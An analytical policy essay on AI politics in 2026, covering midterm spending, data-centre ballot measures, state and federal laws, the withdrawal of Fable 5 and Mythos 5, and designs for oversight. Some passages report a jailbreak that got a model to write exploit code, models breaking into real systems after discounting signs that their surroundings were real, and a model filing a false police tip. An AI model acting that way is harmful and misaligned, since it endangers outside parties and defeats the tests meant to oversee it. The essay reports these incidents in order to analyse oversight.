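A political committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because committees can support candidates who are certain to win. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won 84 of 92 races (91%), but that included all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million of general election money on safe seats.

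Crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. Most of the money came from crypto companies, so these totals don't show how voters judged AI.

The losses also coincided with a national swing to the Democrats, who won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans lost no matter which AI network had supported them. If voters had been punishing ties to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better. The simplest explanation is the national swing. A fairer test would compare Republicans in similar districts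 who did and did not receive AI money.

The AI industry seems to have noticed that it is unpopular. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI political committees changed tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres than on AI companies. By Mills's count, they opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, approving 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions.

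Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others approved outright bans. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 41 places are not representative of the country. But a September Quinnipiac University poll found that 72% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Mills, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

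These votes became policy quickly because residents did not have to rank data centres above the cost of living, find a party that agreed with them, or wait for a legislator to resist a lobbyist. Residents also needed little trust in the government's competence, because a town can enforce a ban by refusing a building permit. A regulator that judges the safety of an AI model, by contrast, needs expert staff and access to the model.

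Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of demand for rules on AI companies. Voters worried about electricity bills, water and noise, which would be problems even if every AI model were safe. Wider unease about technology also contributed to the opposition. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres soulless, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When they heard that data centres also support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

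Several Democrats who opposed data centres won statewide races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) names the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with many data centres and long Republican control of the governorship. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). These promises are about land, power and taxes, and none of them would require OpenAI to test a model.

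Exit polls cannot show that opposition to data centres won these races. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Voters who already disliked the president could also call data centres a major factor in their vote even if the issue didn't change it.

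Reason adds that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to try the message. Neither explanation has been tested.

### What American legislatures have passed

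The November 2026 elections could not have changed federal law by December, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The earlier record of public support for regulation becoming law is mixed.

| Measure | Main provisions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Safety precautions, the ability to shut a model down, liability for severe harm | Passed the legislature; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
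| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Law since May 2025 |
| Federal ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Would have stopped states from applying most of their own AI rules | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
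| New York RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligent AI, pause on advanced development, a new federal department | Introduced in September 2026; not law |

California and New York passed laws regulating AI companies without waiting for the issue to decide an election, but both laws are milder than the bills that came before them. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which several large AI companies had opposed, California's legislators wrote SB 53, which is mainly about transparency and which Anthropic endorsed. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.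 In New York, negotiations between the governor and the legislature cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

Polls that ask whether people want "more regulation" cannot detect this kind of compromise. New York voters who wanted regulation got a law, but they may never learn that the maximum penalty fell by 90%.

The Senate's 99–1 vote is the clearest defeat for companies that wanted to avoid state rules. Public opinion was on the winning side, but so were child-safety groups and 17 Republican governors, who objected to losing their states' powers. Opponents also only had to block a new law, which is easier than passing one. Supporters of a federal override tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach one to a defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal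 a state law, and in November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law to override the states.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act met all three conditions that political scientists emphasise. Fake sexual images were an alarming and easily understood harm, both parties supported the bill, and large technology companies endorsed it. Mandatory testing of advanced models also has broad public support, but the harm it is meant to prevent is harder to picture, and some of the companies that would have to comply are funding efforts to defeat its supporters.

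The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Even with Democrats in control, such a bill would face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a president who opposes slowing AI down. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

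### Delay in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a broad law on AI, in April 2021. Few voters were asking for such a law then, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so public pressure cannot explain why the EU acted first. Commission officials draft EU laws and can take up subjects that voters have barely noticed.

Pressure from business increased after the law passed. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers then moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

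The missing standards were a real problem, so lobbying does not fully explain the delay. Legislators also kept the timetable for the most advanced models. But there was no sign that Europeans had stopped wanting rules. Few voters follow when a chapter of a technical law takes effect, and Culpepper found that business has the most influence over decisions that get little public attention.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority but has not introduced a bill to create these rules. The public would probably welcome one. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025), 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

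The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on principles for AI before Britain legislates. In a November 2026 speech, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he expects such principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

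There is a reasonable case for seeking agreement in the G20 before passing a national law. AI companies operate across borders, and a country that regulates alone may lose investment without making the technology much safer. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so agreement could take years or produce only vague commitments. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had already delayed their AI bill to stay closer to the Trump administration. A British government with a large majority can usually pass what it wants, so deadlock in Parliament cannot explain the lack of a law.

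### Distrust, or low salience and lobbying?

Distrust could weaken pressure for a law even if it doesn't reduce support for one in polls. Someone who wants AI regulated but expects Congress to write a bad law has little reason to call her senator about it. If many people think this way, legislators will hear from companies and not from the majority. This explanation fits Bullock and colleagues' data, in which people who believe governments are able to regulate AI are more likely to want a slowdown. It also fits the number of people who see neither party as better on AI.

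Congress has passed major regulation when trust in government was very low. In spring 2010, Pew found that 22% of Americans trusted the government in Washington always or most of the time. That July, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks and created a new consumer regulator. The financial crisis had drawn public attention to banking, and Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Heavy lobbying by banks weakened parts of the law but did not stop it.

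Differences between countries don't support the distrust explanation either. Ipsos found even less trust in the government on AI in Hungary than in Great Britain, but Hungarians are covered by the EU's AI Act and the British have no equivalent. The difference is in who makes the law. Within the United States, California has acted while Congress has failed to, even though both serve the same distrustful public.

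Lobbying and the low priority most voters give the issue explain more of the record. Voters got their way on local data centres, where they cared and could decide directly, and on fake sexual images, where no major company resisted. On the safety of advanced models, where few people base their vote on the issue and companies monitor every clause, legislators have passed mild laws or none. But this explanation doesn't account for the EU's decision to legislate in 2021, and it understates the importance of a president who can veto a bill however much voters care about it.

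Distrust may also be part of why AI matters little to voters, since people may give an issue less weight when they think no politician will handle it well. A pollster could test this by asking supporters of AI regulation how much the issue matters to their vote, and comparing those who think the government could regulate AI effectively with those who don't. If the issue matters just as much to the doubters, distrust is probably not what keeps AI from deciding elections.

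## What oversight of AI companies needs in practice

In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. The government could act against a leading AI company even though most Americans had little confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. But it did not publish the order or the reasons for it, so the public had little basis for judging the decision.

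Oversight has six requirements, and public trust affects each by a different route.

| Requirement | What it involves | How public trust affects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | A law that lets an overseer demand or forbid something | Indirectly, through legislators' willingness to create new powers; existing powers remain whatever the polls find |
| Information | Access to models, test results and incident reports | Indirectly, because distrust of companies adds to the pressure for compulsory reporting |
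| Technical staff | People who can test a model and interpret the results | Weakly, through budgets and an agency's appeal to recruits |
| Independence | Freedom from pressure by companies and politicians | Mostly in reverse, since independence makes an overseer easier to trust |
| Enforcement | Power to fine a company, correct a fault or stop a release | Little at first; unpopular enforcement may not survive the next election |
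| Public acceptance | Willingness to live with the overseer's decisions and their costs | Directly |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

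On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the danger had been small, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they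 were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn, unless the government knew something it did not publish.

The legal authority came from export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this to keep chips from particular buyers in China, but it had never before used the power to shut out every foreigner in the world. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the department's letter to Anthropic relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies.

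Export law is a poor tool for AI safety because it controls who may receive a technology, not whether the technology is safe. If Anthropic had been able to verify passports, American hackers could have kept using Fable 5. Americans lost access to the models only because the company could not distinguish them from other users.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, since it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Some observers also suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. That suspicion may be wrong, but most of Verasight's respondents that month knew too little about the dispute to have an opinion, and the government had told them very little.

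### From voluntary review to approval

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. By the same deadline, they had to set up a framework through which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security noted that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute.

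Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that a de facto licensing system now exists. He introduced the term to Lawfare's readers in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and made the case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad release. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used similar language about Anthropic, saying his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos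 5*.

The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of President Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the arrangement to Semafor as de facto licensing. Their evidence is strong for June and July, when two leading companies waited for the government before releasing a model widely. It is weaker for the period since, because no company is known to have suffered for refusing a request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

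Even as a licensing system, the arrangement would have large gaps. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might escape review if it were poor at hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the framework, found that it gave no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" and excluded open models, which anyone can download. Congress may find it hard to bring open models under review. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

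### What secrecy does to public judgement

The White House finished the framework around 1 August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish the document. Companies that had commented on a draft had to rely largely on their memory of it. Semafor reported that people in the industry were concerned that firms outside the meetings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

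The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Its letter of 30 October listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

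- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments in early November.

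There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. Publishing the hacking benchmark could help attackers, and it could help developers train a model to pass. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts this but argues that blanket secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. The reasons for classifying the benchmark do not obviously apply to who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.

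The public has lost another source of evidence. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests while agencies implemented the order.

Conner gives a hypothetical example in which the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that this has happened, but a voter who wonders about it can only judge whether this president would do such a thing, and her answer will depend mostly on her party. The partisan swings in Pew's data on confidence in regulation are what one would expect when people have so little other information.

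Secrecy also hides the federal reviewers' record from Americans, so they cannot reward the reviewers for a careful test or punish them for a careless one. In the game theorists' models, regulation worked because users knew each regulator's record.

### Companies decide what overseers hear

Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour by AI models in 2026 came from the companies that built them. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed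 break-ins by their own models.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its AI models. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

These admissions are fairly credible, since a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing incident. They are much less useful for comparing companies. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and finds and reports 40% of them, while another has 20 and reports 10%. The public hears of four incidents at the first company and two at the second, and may well trust the second more, although it actually had twice as many incidents. If the companies that disclose the most are distrusted the most, companies have a reason to look less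 carefully for incidents.

Outsiders catch some incidents. UK government testers reported one case involving Claude that was not among Anthropic's four. But victims may not recognise what has happened to them. The false murder tip was marked as spam, and recipients can't tell from a spam message that an AI model sent it.

The federal framework does little to reduce this dependence. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. A breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had just exposed this gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The EU requires makers of the most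 advanced models to report serious incidents. Both systems still depend on the company to notice the incident and classify it correctly. An overseer needs some power to check for itself, for example by inspecting the logs of a company's internal tests.

### Staff, money and independence

The bodies that test or supervise advanced AI in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have very different combinations of resources and power.

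| Body | Resources | Powers over AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute | Tests models by agreement; cannot demand access or stop a release |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models by agreement; cannot demand access or stop a release |
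| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025; initial budget of €46.5 million | Can demand documents and access, order corrections and fine companies |

The British institute has had perhaps eight times as much money as its American counterpart, but no more legal power. The EU's office has legal power, but its staff also work on research funding and on helping businesses adopt AI, so the number who can examine a frontier model is much smaller than 125. The American figure leaves out the National Security Agency (NSA), which now runs the classified benchmark and has far greater technical resources.

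Companies fill some of the gaps. In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. Such help may be the quickest way for a small agency to learn how a new model works, but the agency would then need the goodwill of a company it might have to criticise.

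Independence from politicians is a separate problem. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for review and decides which models meet it. The director serves under the president, and no outside body checks the decision. The UK's testers belong to a government department and the EU's belong to the European Commission, both of which also promote the AI industry. CAISI is in a similar position at the US Commerce Department.

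The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics doubted that it would put safety first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Distrust led to a better design in that case, but the change took almost three decades, and nuclear power was growing much more slowly than AI is.

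### Designs for low trust

People distrust overseers for different reasons, and a design that answers one reason may do nothing about another.

| Design | Distrust it answers | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agency | Politicians will use oversight for their own ends | The industry may capture it, or a president may take control |
| Licensed outside auditors | Government lacks expertise; companies cannot judge themselves | Auditors may please the companies that pay them |
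| Mandatory disclosure | Companies hide problems | Few people can interpret the information |
| Liability | Companies put profit before safety | It acts after the harm, which may be too large to pay for |
| International body | Any one government will favour its own companies | Countries can refuse inspections or leave |
| Citizens' assembly | Experts and politicians ignore ordinary people | Its recommendations seldom bind anyone |

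The best evidence for independent agencies comes from central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Countries whose voters disliked inflation may have been more willing to create such banks, so independence may explain only part of the difference. Legal guarantees of independence can also fail. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1935 Supreme Court precedent protected such officials from dismissal without cause.

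An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditors of AI companies might be similarly honest if a regulator assigned and paid them. They would have a harder job than the pollution auditors, who could compare a reading with a legal limit, because there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe.

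Outside auditors would also fit Americans' preference for independent experts. Fathom, one of the organisations that reported this preference, campaigns for such a system, so it has an interest in the result.

Disclosure is popular with legislators, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data, traced the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak across southern California, and found no clear effect of the grades. A safety report on an AI model is far harder to read than a letter grade in a restaurant window, so its main readers would be journalists, researchers and rival companies.

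Liability can make employers more careful. Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be at least a fifth more common without workers' compensation, which makes employers or their insurers pay for injuries. Workplace injuries are frequent and usually easy to trace to an employer, so insurers can charge dangerous firms more. Nobody has comparable data on AI disasters, and a company that caused a very large one would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Liability suits common harms better, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

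Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then sought wider access, but each country had to agree to it. An AI inspectorate that could examine only the models companies chose to declare would have the same weakness. The American framework already has this weakness, because developers decide whether to come forward.

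### What people decide when they deliberate

In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers select members of the public by lot or quota, give them time with experts and ask for recommendations. In 2019, two 18-member juries in England each spent five days considering whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy.

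A poll on whether "AI should explain its decisions" would have missed this distinction. But 36 people cannot represent a country, and the organisers had decided in advance to ask about accuracy and explanations, so jurors who would have preferred to keep AI out of criminal justice altogether had a less obvious way to say so.

Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran a much larger exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's suggestions, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a small model on the rules that had wide support. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. Participants voted without discussing the statements, so the exercise involved less deliberation than the juries. It showed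 that a company can turn public input into a working model, but Anthropic chose the question, selected the final rules and remained free to ignore them.

The usual weakness of citizens' assemblies is that governments are free to ignore their recommendations. In France, President Macron promised to put forward the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens without filtering them, but the government later weakened or dropped many. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI would probably increase trust only if its members knew beforehand who had to respond to their recommendations, and by when.

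### Should overseers try to raise trust?

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. She thinks that raising trust is the wrong aim. To tell who is trustworthy, people need evidence about whether a person or institution is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. Publishing more information does not help if nobody can use it, and strict performance targets can make an institution worse at its real work.

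By O'Neill's standard, a publicity campaign that doubled confidence in federal AI regulation would achieve nothing useful if the regulation stayed the same. Few Americans have firm confidence in reviewers whose rules and results are secret, and this is not a failing in the public. Her argument gives people with no evidence about a reviewer a reason to withhold judgement, but not quite a reason to distrust the reviewer, who may be doing excellent work.

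The main reply is that oversight without public consent does not last. Australia introduced a price on carbon emissions in 2012. The opposition campaigned against it, won the 2013 election and repealed it the following year, even though emissions from electricity had been falling. An honest and competent AI regulator could likewise lose its powers before most voters noticed its work.

The Australian case is only partly comparable, because households saw the carbon price in their electricity bills, while AI companies would pay most of the direct costs of safety testing. People can also consent to oversight without trusting the overseer. Most Americans already want more regulation from a government they doubt, much as people who think judges are biased may still want courts. They can accept such an overseer if it has to explain its decisions, if people can challenge them, and if its powers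 are limited.

Critics of the current American system have asked for limits of this kind, though they disagree about how much regulation there should be. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any government gatekeeper will become a political tool for the administration that inherits it, and prefers voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. After its models spent three weeks under export controls, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer, with a transparent process.

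Congress would have to write most of those limits into law. Until it does, American oversight of advanced models rests on an executive order that any president can revoke and on export powers that the Commerce Department can use again without publishing its reasons.
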